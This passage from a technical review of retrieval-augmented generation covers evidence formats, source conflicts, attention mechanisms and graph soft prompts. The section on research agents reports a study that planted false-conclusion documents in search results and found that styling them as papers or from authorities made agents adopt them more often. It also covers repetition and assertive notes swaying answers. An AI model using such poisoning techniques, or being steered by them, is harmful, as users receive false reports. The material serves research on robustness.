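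SIG_Trivial is the better test, and the gains on it were much smaller, averaging 1.7 points for supervised fine-tuning and 3.7 for DPO. DPO's seven-point gain on style is the most convincing. A model that gets both versions wrong still counts as robust, so these scores don't show whether the trained models answered more questions correctly.

### Keeping the HTML of a web page

The HTML in SURE was just a wrapper around a short paragraph, so it added tags without adding information. On a real web page, tags mark headings and the cells of tables, and this structure disappears when software extracts the plain text. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *HtmlRAG*, therefore argue for keeping the tags. The pages they retrieved averaged more than 80,000 tokens, over 90% of which was styling, scripts and other clutter. They removed the clutter and kept the structural tags, which cut the pages to about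 6% of their original length. Llama 3.1 70B then answered 400 questions from each of several datasets, with up to 128,000 tokens of retrieved pages:

| Dataset (score) | Raw HTML | Plain text | Markdown | Cleaned HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (Hit@1) | 44.0 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| Natural Questions (Hit@1) | 46.8 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| TriviaQA (Hit@1) | 81.5 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 95.0 |
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 28.0 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
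| MuSiQue (exact match) | 3.3 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 10.8 |

Raw HTML clearly did worst. Cleaned HTML and plain text never differed by more than two points, or eight questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The full *HtmlRAG* system also deletes parts of each page that seem irrelevant to the question, and it reached 68.5% on ASQA with only 4,000 tokens of evidence. This suggests choosing the right content helps far more than keeping the tags.

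Newer results are similar. *PIXELRAG* (2026), which introduces a system that retrieves screenshots of web pages, also tests a version that searches and reads raw HTML. The HTML version found relevant pages about as well as a plain-text system but gave worse answers on nearly every benchmark. For tables inside documents, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compares HTML with Markdown on recent open models. Markdown used 8% to 17% fewer tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. HTML may still be worth the extra tokens for tables with merged cells or several levels of headings, which Markdown flattens.

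### When passages disagree

A web search on a disputed question returns passages that support different answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models from 2023 one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no" on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then edited the "yes" passage to see whether the models answered "yes" more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or even made the passage less convincing. Starting it with "The following text is about the question" and the question itself made it substantially more convincing. The models' answers seemed to depend on a passage's relevance to the question and mostly not on the signs of quality that people look for.

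Models do respond to a label that names the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to made-up sources. Overall, models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. In SURE, by contrast, adding a web address changed few answers, probably because the model saw only one passage, with no other passage to contradict it.

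Repetition could reverse this preference. When the social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, and the preference shifted by about 30 percentage points on average. Attributing a single copy to two users shifted it by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. This is a problem for RAG because many websites copy each other. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

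Layout affects these conflicts too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, gave ten models two contradictory claims in different formats. The models' answers more often matched the claim in prose or knowledge-graph triples than the one in a table or infobox (the fact box on a Wikipedia page). Only 3% to 24% of replies acknowledged both claims, but the share was much higher when both were in prose. GPT-4o mini had converted the original prose into the other formats. In a sample that was checked, 98.7% of the conversions were factually accurate, but a table may still omit some of the explanation that made the prose persuasive.

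The effect also appears in research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the search results for 100 research tasks. They compared four styles of document and three levels of authority for the institution behind it. The table gives the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion:

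| Planted documents | Average of six open-source set-ups | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | 61.0 | 54 |
| Blog | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post | 37.5 | 28 |
| High authority | 61.0 | 54 |
| Medium authority | 57.7 | 46 |
| Low authority | 46.2 | 8 |

Without a planted document, none of the open-source set-ups adopted the false conclusion. A model wrote each document separately, so a "paper" may have contained more detailed support than a "post" as well as looking more scholarly. The 23.5-point gap between them therefore can't be attributed to style alone. The authority comparison has a similar weakness, but Gemini's drop from 54% to 8% is too large to dismiss.

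*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that naming a more authoritative source moved four models towards clearly false claims, but further from claims worded in absolute terms.

### Confident and hedged wording

The best-controlled experiments on confident wording use short notes in the prompt instead of retrieved passages. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it reliably answered correctly, along with a note recommending a wrong option. Some notes were assertive ("The answer is B") and others were hedged ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure"). Assertive wording raised the error rate by 10 to 27 points, and so did attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant. *AfriSyCo* (2026) similarly reports that assertive follow-up messages made models about 30 points more likely to choose the option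 named in the message.

The note's position also mattered. When the note included a false argument for the wrong option, the error rate was 67% if it came before the question and 40% if it came after the answer options. RAG prompts usually put the evidence before the question, where a persuasive but false passage might do more harm. However, Ni tested only one model and did not use retrieved documents.

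The effects are much weaker in real search results. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues collected 5,490 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence, mostly from web searches. They measured how far the evidence moved two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, towards the verdict it supported. Hedging, references to other sources and similarity to the claim each correlated only weakly with this shift. Whether the evidence came from a fact-checking site was a better predictor, especially when the evidence refuted the claim. Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checking articles combine several persuasive features, such as direct language and multiple arguments about the exact claim. If so, changing one feature at a time, as most of the controlled experiments do, may miss their combined effect.

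## What inside the model makes it miss facts that are in the prompt?

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. In the attention part, units called heads pass information between tokens, and each head has its own weights for how much to take from each earlier token. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, and much of the model's parametric knowledge seems to be stored there.

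A fact in the prompt can fail to affect the answer because attention doesn't pick it up, or because later processing overrides it with something the model learned in training. The strongest evidence concerns attention, because when researchers switch off a small share of a model's attention heads, the model loses the ability to find facts in its prompt. By contrast, the main explanation proposed for triples in particular rests on correlations.

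### Two measures of how a model reads triples

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) devised one measure for attention and another for feed-forward layers. They gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, 5,000 one-hop questions from MetaQA, each with 20 triples that included an answer.

Structural shortcut reliance (SSR) concerns the shortest path between the question and the correct answer. For "Where was Marie Curie born?", this path is the single triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). While the model generates its answer, some share of each head's attention, a(path), goes to the triples on the path, and the rest, a(other), goes to the other triples and the remaining text. Then:

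SSR = average of [a(path) − a(other)]

The average covers all layers, heads and answer tokens. If 80% of the attention goes to the path, SSR is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The semantic alignment score (SAS) measures how closely the model's internal representation of its answer resembles the supplied facts. For each answer token t, Li and colleagues took the model's vector h(t) from the second-to-last layer. They also used the model to compute a vector g(i) for each triple i on or near the path. Then:

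SAS = average over t of the highest cos(h(t), g(i))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An answer counted as wrong if it was not an exact match and its token F1 was below 0.3. Li and colleagues split the answers at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. They did the same for two-hop MetaQA questions and for 2,000 questions about tables from a dataset called WikiTableQuestions, with each cell written as a triple. The error rates, in per cent, were:

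| Attention to the path (SSR) | Similarity to the facts (SAS) | One-hop | Two-hop | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models make errors when attention concentrates on a shortcut, and when feed-forward layers fail to retain the supplied facts and rely on parametric knowledge instead.

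### How much the two measures explain

The results for SAS are fairly consistent, with fewer errors among high-similarity answers in all three datasets at either level of attention. The results for SSR vary. Among low-similarity answers, the model made twice as many errors on one-hop answers when its attention to the path was lower, but three times as many on two-hop answers when its attention was higher.

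"Shortcut" is also an odd name for these triples, since they contain the answer. A model that uses the prompt well should attend to the triple about Marie Curie's birth and needs little from the other 19. The number of triples on the path may matter too. If a question has many correct answers, such as every film with a certain actor, the path may fill much of the prompt and draw more attention for that reason alone. Such questions may also be harder. The median SSR of 0.727 means about 86% of attention went to the path, which would be surprisingly high for one triple in 20.

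A low SAS can't be attributed to the feed-forward layers, because by the second-to-last layer a token's vector combines the output of nearly all the attention and feed-forward layers. The vector for the answer "Warsaw" will also tend to resemble a triple that contains the word "Warsaw", so a low SAS may partly be a sign of a wrong answer rather than its cause.

Neither measure is a good predictor of whether a single answer is correct. The correlation with correctness was −0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, or about 0.2% and 2% of the variation. Li and colleagues found differences in the same direction with three-hop MetaQA, ComplexWebQuestions and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so the pattern is probably not limited to Llama-2. But they describe their analysis as observational, so it can't show that either pattern causes errors.

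They also trained a detector that uses the two measures to spot wrong answers. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, was 0.834 for Llama-2-7B and 0.853 for Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best existing method they tried on Llama-2 reached 0.691.

An earlier version of the work makes these scores look much less impressive. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported the same scores for a detector that also used surface features of the answer, such as its length and the number of commas. With SSR and SAS alone, the AUC was only 0.657 and 0.673, which on Llama-2 is below the best existing method. The 2026 version attributes the higher scores to SSR and SAS and doesn't mention the surface features. The detector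 as described also could not check a reply to a new question, because finding the path requires the correct answer.

### Attention to answers in triples and in prose

Dai and colleagues used attention to explain why their models answered more accurately from shuffled triples than from fluent text. They measured how much attention the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, paid to the answer's words in the evidence. They gave the two Vicuna models triples, prose written by the graph-to-text model MVP, or both together. The average shares, presumably in per cent, were:

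| Model and dataset | Triples alone | Prose alone | Triples, given both | Prose, given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, KQAPro | 3.80 | 2.46 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| Vicuna 7B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 0.89 |
| Vicuna 13B, KQAPro | 4.69 | 2.78 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Vicuna 13B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 3.78 | 2.10 | 2.57 | 1.40 |

Answers in triples received more attention every time. But Dai and colleagues looked only at the final layer and did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy changed. A model might attend more to the answer because earlier layers have already identified it.

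Attention to the answer's location is associated with success in Dai and colleagues' study and with failure in Li and colleagues' study. The measurements don't contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues compared two formats and measured attention only to the answer's own words, while Li and colleagues compared questions within one format and measured attention to whole triples, over all layers. The interpretations are harder to reconcile, because Li and colleagues treat concentrated attention on the answer's triple as a fault. Experiments that change attention directly are evidence against that view.

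### Switching off the heads that find facts

Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying from the prompt. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual way to find them. Experimenters hide an answer in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. A head scores a point each time the model generates an answer token while the head attends most strongly to that same token in the hidden answer. The highest-scoring heads count as retrieval heads.

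Two groups of researchers switched such heads off and tested whether models could still find facts in long prompts. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and *HeadMem* (2026) used prompts of about 32,000. The scores are in per cent:

| Experiment | Heads switched off | Score before | Score after | Score with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
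| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, OLMo-2 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Qwen2.5 | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| *HeadMem*, Llama | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | – |
| *HeadMem*, Qwen2.5 | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (median) |

The control with random heads shows that the damage doesn't come simply from removing part of the model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) adds that models without their retrieval heads tend to lose track of names and of their own chain of reasoning.

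The heads in *HeadMem* work largely by matching words from the question to words in the text, so they miss evidence that shares no word with the question. Once the model has all the pieces of a chain, it combines them well. This may explain why multi-hop questions are difficult. "Marie Curie's birthplace is the capital of which country?" shares a name with the triple about her birth, but it never mentions Warsaw, and "capital of" matches the triples about Poland and France equally well. Word matching could also explain why relation codes do harm, since "country" has no match in "P17". Nobody has tested either explanation on retrieved triples.

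Copying a name also depends on the words around it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that introduced a person and then asked for the name. They stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but still let the model attend to it when answering. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell", which exact-match scoring would mark as wrong. With two of the five prompts, it often named someone else or nobody. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name again in just two early layers reversed much of this effect.

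The copying happened in the second half of the model, in one group of layers around the 20th of 36 and another near the end. If Vicuna works similarly, the final layer, which Dai and colleagues examined, shows only part of the copying.

### Choosing between the prompt and memory

Changing attention can also make a model use a fact that it had missed. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), researchers took cases where a model answered from memory and multiplied its strongest attention to the supplied text by ten in three layers. This steered the model towards answering from the text. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that adjusting the strength of certain attention heads changes how often a model repeats a false statement from the prompt instead of giving the true fact. The heads' influence varied with the subject, and it varied more in larger models.

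Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, added vectors to the internal states of three models to make them either copy from the prompt or answer from what they learned in training. Making the models copy was easy and worked at various places in the input, but making them return to what they learned in training was more fragile. This suggests that, in RAG, it may be easier to make a model rely on retrieved evidence than to stop it from relying on bad evidence.

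These experiments show that stronger attention can be enough to correct an answer that didn't reflect the prompt. They don't rule out a fault in the feed-forward layers, because extra attention might compensate for one. Testing the claim by Li and colleagues would require changing the feed-forward output on questions the model gets wrong and seeing whether the answers improve.

### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

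An irrelevant sentence can do harm even when it doesn't suggest a different answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the raw score, or logit, for "Berlin". The score rose by 4.8 when they put "Germany's capital city is Berlin" first, and fell by 1.1 when they put "Computers are useful" first.

They traced part of the loss to a few "intrusion heads". When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads moved some of their attention to it and added support for words such as "computers". Their support for the right answer, "Berlin", fell because they contributed less from the question. The irrelevant sentence did almost nothing to oppose "Berlin" directly.

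Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context at the point where the model answers. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking the context increases its weights on everything else. If 40% of a head's attention was on the context, its other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. On HotpotQA, where questions need two Wikipedia passages and the experimenters added unrelated ones, it recovered 48.5%.

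Blocking 20 heads recovered only 30.5% on average, because some of the additional heads also read useful evidence. Kukreja and colleagues had excluded retrieval heads from the original ten. Even before that exclusion, most of the strongest intrusion heads were not among the strongest retrieval heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found a similar division in a small Llama model, where most of the heads that control overall attention to the context were not the ones that copy from it.

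All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Unrelated triples barely affected the newer models in Canedo's experiments, so this kind of interference may now be weaker, at least in short prompts.

### Links that end up far apart

Writing a graph as text can separate things that the graph connects. Many models encode position by rotating vectors, a method called RoPE, and Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, calculated how this weakens attention over distance. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the original attention score that remains between two related tokens is about:

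1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b

Here δ is the distance in tokens and b is a constant of the model. With b = 10,000, about 44% remains at 100 tokens and 19% at 1,000. A larger b slows the decline.

To test this, Loveland and colleagues listed the nodes of a graph with their labels and neighbours, and asked models for the most common label among one node's neighbours. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, it had usually given the relevant labels a lower priority in its attention. They then raised the attention between connected nodes without retraining the models. On one citation graph, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% for Ministral-3B. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, and at most 5 points for classifying real documents. The adjustment also gives the model the connections between nodes a second time, so distance may not account for the whole gain.

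Studies differ on whether attention follows a graph's links at all. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) reports that attention doesn't match the graph's structure well. *SLASH the Sink* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found attention heads in the middle layers that do group links with the same starting node, but too weakly, because models give a large share of attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Both findings could be right if only a few heads follow the structure.

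Liu and colleagues shifted some attention from the first token to the rest of the prompt. Average accuracy on nine kinds of graph problem rose from 17.4% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.2% to 35.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed for models already fine-tuned on such problems. Some of Qwen's gain may have come from giving usable answers, since before the change it was right on only 39.5% of yes-or-no questions about loops, which is worse than guessing. Both models also gained about 3 points on PathQuestion, a set of questions over a knowledge graph. With only about 100 questions, that is roughly three more correct answers for each model and could easily be chance.

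## What does prompt tuning add when the evidence is already in the prompt as text?

Prompt tuning mostly shows a frozen model what kind of answer to give. A soft prompt of a few learned vectors can raise scores substantially, but much of the gain seems to come from general guidance about the task rather than better reading of the evidence. Some systems compute these vectors from the retrieved subgraph, so the model receives the graph as both text and vectors. In G-Retriever, the most thoroughly tested of these systems, the vector copy has almost no effect on the answers.

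### Training vectors instead of weights

With a soft prompt, the input for one question becomes:

[P; E(f(G)); E(q)]

As before, f(G) is the text of the subgraph and q is the question. E is the model's own embedding table, and P is the soft prompt. Training changes only P, so as to lower the negative log-probability of the right answer:

L(P) = −Σ log p(yₖ | P, f(G), q, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens yₖ of the right answer, and the software adds up the result over all training questions. Suppose the right answer is the single token "Poland" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25. The loss is then −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

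To update P, the software works backwards through the frozen model and calculates how a small change to each number in P would affect the loss. This requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can't do it with a commercial model that only accepts and returns text.

Each embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of ten vectors has 40,960 trainable numbers, compared with about 7 billion weights in the model. The vectors are the same for every question, so they can only encode something that helps across the whole task, such as a tendency to reply with a short name.

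### Virtual tokens between the evidence and the question

In *One Token Can Help!*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put a soft prompt, made of vectors they call virtual tokens, between the retrieved passages and the question. Fifty virtual tokens add about 200,000 parameters to Mistral-7B, or 0.003% of the model. The vectors start as the embeddings of a written instruction to answer the question from the previous passages. Each training example uses only the first k vectors, with k chosen at random, so that a developer can later use as few as one.

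The table gives exact match for Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over 12 question-answering datasets, with three retrieved passages and with none:

| Method | Numbers trained | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Virtual tokens | 0.2 million | 28.4 | 16.3 |
| LoRA | 4 million | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| LoRA, then virtual tokens | 4.2 million | 32.2 | 18.0 |

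Virtual tokens came within 2.4 points of LoRA while training a twentieth as many parameters. A developer can also leave them out when no retrieval is needed, which restores the original model. LoRA, by contrast, lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 31.9% to 17.3%.

However, the tokens raised exact match by 3.7 points even when the prompt contained no evidence, compared with 8.6 points when it did. A good part of the gain therefore doesn't come from reading passages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tokens also help the model recognise the task and the expected form of the answer.

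Results for the base version of Mistral-7B, which has no training in following instructions, support this explanation. On nine of the datasets, its average exact match was 0.02% with the written instruction and 37.4% with virtual tokens. The instruction-trained version rose only from 25.7% to 34.4%. The base model could probably already find many of the answers, since 0.2 million numbers are unlikely to have taught it to read. With the written instruction, it probably surrounded those answers with other text, for which exact match gives no credit.

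The position of the tokens made a large difference. Average exact match on the nine datasets was 34.4% with the tokens between the passages and the question, 33.8% with them after the question, and 6.5% with them at the front. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model processes text from left to right, so vectors at the front can't contain any information from the passages. That can't be the whole reason, because a single vector at the front works well in G-Retriever. The training also starts from a written instruction that mentions "previous" passages, which may have put the front version at a disadvantage because no passages come before the tokens there.

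The tokens transfer fairly well to other retrievers. Zhu and colleagues trained them on passages found by a neural retriever, E5-large. With passages from BM25, an older keyword method, the tokens still raised exact match from 21.2% to 30.9%. The tokens transfer less reliably between sets of questions. Tokens trained only on TriviaQA averaged 26.7% over the nine datasets, barely more than the written instruction did, while tokens trained only on Natural Questions averaged 32.1%.

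### Turning a subgraph into a vector

Graph tokens, by contrast, are meant to carry evidence about one question. A graph neural network starts with a vector for each entity and repeatedly updates it with information from the entity's neighbours. In the running example, the vector for Warsaw gains information about Marie Curie in the first round, and the vector for Poland can gain it from Warsaw in the second. The software then combines the entity vectors into one, and a small network called a projector converts the result into a vector as wide as the language model's embeddings.

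Tian, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, used this method, GNP for short, for multiple-choice questions. Their software retrieves everything within two hops of the entities named in the question and the options. The model receives this subgraph only as a vector, with no text version. To encourage the vector to reflect the graph's structure, they added a second loss. The software hides some of the links, the graph network has to predict them, and training minimises:

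L = L(answer) + λ L(hidden links)

The constant λ sets how much the second loss counts. With a frozen FLAN-T5 model of 3 billion weights, average accuracy on six sets of commonsense and biomedical questions was:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No graph | 64.5 |
| Triples as text, best of four versions | 60.3 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 66.0 |
| GNP | 74.4 |
| LoRA | 76.2 |
| LoRA with GNP | 77.4 |

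GNP's 8.4-point lead over an ordinary soft prompt may come from its extra trained parameters rather than from useful facts in the vector. GNP trains a whole graph network and projector, while the soft prompt is only a few vectors. The model could improve just as much through ordinary training. LoRA alone scored higher than GNP, and adding GNP to LoRA gained only another 1.2 points. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the soft prompt scored 66.7%, GNP 89.4%, and LoRA alone 92.7%.

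GNP's design makes the result harder to interpret. According to the published formula, each entity's final vector is a weighted average of vectors for the words in the question and options, and the graph affects only the weights. The finished token could therefore contain a lot of information about the question and very little about the graph. Giving the trained system the wrong subgraph would test more directly whether the graph matters.

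Perozzi and colleagues introduced GraphToken in 2024 for synthetic problems about graph structure. It also computes a soft prompt from a graph for a frozen model. The results below for questions about real facts come from the G-Retriever paper, which used GraphToken as a baseline.

### G-Retriever step by step

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, gave the model each subgraph both as text and as a graph token. For one question, the system works like this:

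1. **Indexing.** Before any question arrives, a sentence encoder turns the text of every entity and link in the graph into a vector.
2. **Search.** The same encoder turns the question into a vector, and software finds the most similar entities and links. On WebQSP it takes the top three entities and the top five links.
3. **Subgraph.** Each of these receives a prize, with larger prizes for closer matches. Every link also has a fixed cost, which is 0.5 on WebQSP. An algorithm looks for a connected subgraph with the highest total prize after costs.
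4. **Text.** Software writes the subgraph as a list of entities and a list of links, and cuts it off at 512 tokens.
5. **Graph token.** A graph neural network processes the same subgraph, software averages the entity vectors, and a projector turns the average into one token.
6. **Answer.** A frozen Llama-2-7B receives the graph token, then the text, then the question.

The third step can recover links that a similarity search would miss. Suppose Marie Curie has a prize of 3, the link from Warsaw to Poland has a prize of 5, and the "born in" link from Marie Curie to Warsaw has none. The Warsaw–Poland link alone is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. Adding the "born in" link subtracts another 0.5 but brings in Marie Curie's prize, for a total of 3 + 5 − 1 = 7, so the algorithm includes it. On WebQSP, this step reduced the average graph's text from 100,627 tokens to 610.

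In G-Retriever's notation, the subgraph from the running example would be:

```
node_id,node_attr
0,marie curie
1,warsaw
2,poland
3,paris
4,france
src,edge_attr,dst
0,born in,1
1,capital of,2
0,worked in,3
3,capital of,4
```

Like Turtle, this layout refers to entities by identifiers, so the model has to look up what 1 and 2 stand for. He et al. chose it because it was simple and worked, and they did not search for the best layout.

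The projector has two layers. If h is the average entity vector, the graph token is:

t = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training uses the same loss as for an ordinary soft prompt, but instead of P it adjusts the graph network and the projector, which together have 31.5 million parameters.

He and colleagues tested G-Retriever on three datasets. In ExplaGraphs, the model reads two arguments and a small graph of commonsense facts, and says whether one argument supports or counters the other. SceneGraphs has questions about the objects in a picture, which a graph describes. The third dataset is WebQSP. The scores are accuracy for the first two and Hit@1 for WebQSP, where a reply counts if it contains a gold answer:

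| Method | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph as text, no training | 56.5 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 57.6 | 63.4 | 48.3 |
| GraphToken | 85.1 | 49.0 | 57.1 |
| G-Retriever | 85.2 | 81.3 | 70.5 |
| LoRA | 85.4 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| G-Retriever with LoRA | 87.1 | 86.8 | 73.8 |

G-Retriever's lead over the soft prompt on WebQSP is probably due in large part to better retrieval. Training the soft prompt took 18.7 minutes per pass through the WebQSP data, the same time that He and colleagues report for graphs before retrieval. G-Retriever took 6.2 minutes, their figure for graphs after retrieval. The soft prompt therefore seems to have been trained on unfiltered graphs, and the model would have seen only the first 512 tokens of each. Llama-2 without fine-tuning scored 61.2% from the question alone, so the truncated graph text may have hurt more than it helped.

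They also removed one part of G-Retriever at a time and trained it again on WebQSP:

| Version | Hit@1 | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 70.49 | – | – |
| Without the graph encoder | 54.62 | 15.87 | 22.51% |
| Without the text | 56.96 | 13.53 | 19.19% |
| Without retrieval | 63.84 | 6.65 | 9.43% |
| Without the projector | 69.70 | 0.79 | 1.11% |

He and colleagues concluded that the graph encoder and the text complement each other. This conclusion seemed reasonable, since removing either one lowered performance by more than 13 points.

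*GRAG* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further. It retrieves whole neighbourhoods, each containing one entity and everything within a few hops of it. A small network then compares each entity and link with the question and scales down the irrelevant ones before they enter the graph encoder. The text version is a hierarchy that starts from the central entity and works outwards, with any leftover links inserted where they belong. Hu and colleagues report that a frozen Llama-2-7B with GRAG beat a fine-tuned one on every task, but the fine-tuned model had no retrieved evidence, so the comparison doesn't show what the graph token contributed.

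### Nearly the same token for every question

If graph tokens carry evidence, they should differ from one question to the next. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between G-Retriever's tokens for different test questions. It averaged between 0.985 and 0.998, depending on the set-up, so the tokens all pointed in almost the same direction. The question-specific part of a token was only 4% to 12% as long as the part that all tokens shared. The researchers call this token collapse. They found it on all three datasets, with three types of graph encoder, and with both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, whether the language model was frozen or tuned with LoRA.

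Similar tokens could still contain small but useful differences. To find out, they replaced the token in the trained system and left everything else alone:

| Input to the trained system | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| Average token from the training set | 85.38 | 81.00 | 68.49 |
| Token from another question | 84.30 | 80.15 | 69.41 |
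| Token computed from another graph | 84.48 | 80.25 | 69.78 |
| All zeros instead of a token | 3.61 | 11.30 | 10.69 |
| Own token, but no text | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |

On WebQSP, a token from the wrong graph lowered Hit@1 by only 0.55 points. Two identical runs of the system differed by 1.04 points, so Di Francesco and colleagues disregarded differences below two points. They also measured the probability of the gold answer, which is more sensitive. A token from another question lowered that probability by about 2% per answer token, so the question-specific part has a slight influence.

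Setting the token to zero, by contrast, severely hurt performance. The model depends heavily on having a token of the right kind, but it hardly matters which question the token came from. The zero token probably gives the model no guidance on how to reply. The model was the base version of Llama-2, which doesn't answer this prompt properly without training.

Removing the text lowered the WebQSP score by 29 points. This may exaggerate how much the text contributes, because the system was trained only on prompts with text. The version that He and colleagues trained without text scored only 13.5 points lower. With the text removed, the token was the only source of information about the graph. Replacing it with a token from the wrong graph still lowered the score by only 0.86 points, so the model had not learned to get facts from the token.

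Later systems have the same problem. Di Francesco and colleagues tested GRAG and two other methods on WebQSP, using G-Retriever's subgraphs, and found that their tokens had average cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The tokens were nearly identical even in GraSP, one of the three methods, which makes a separate token for every retrieved entity. Giving GRAG a token from the wrong graph raised Hit@1 by 0.06. The researchers adapted the published systems and trained each version only once, so these results are less certain than those for G-Retriever.

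### Why the original ablation was misleading

When He and colleagues replaced the graph encoder with ten trainable vectors, they removed the graph and the projector and cut the number of trained parameters from 31.5 million to 40,960. Any of these changes could have caused the 15.9-point drop.

Di Francesco and colleagues separated them with a better control. They kept the projector and fed it a learned constant, which never depends on any graph. The result is the same token for every question:

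| What supplies the soft prompt | Numbers trained | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph encoder and projector | 31.5 million | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| Learned constant and projector | 10.5 million | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |
| Ten vectors, trained directly | 40,960 | 60.60 | 70.22 | 52.21 |

The constant did as well as the graph on all three datasets, so the loss in the original ablation came mostly from how the vectors were trained.

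The constant's 19-point lead over ten directly trained vectors on WebQSP is still surprising. Di Francesco and colleagues note that the two differ in both structure and number of trained parameters, but they don't say which matters. After training, the projector always turns the constant into the same vector of 4,096 numbers. A developer could store that vector and discard the projector, so the extra parameters can matter only during training.

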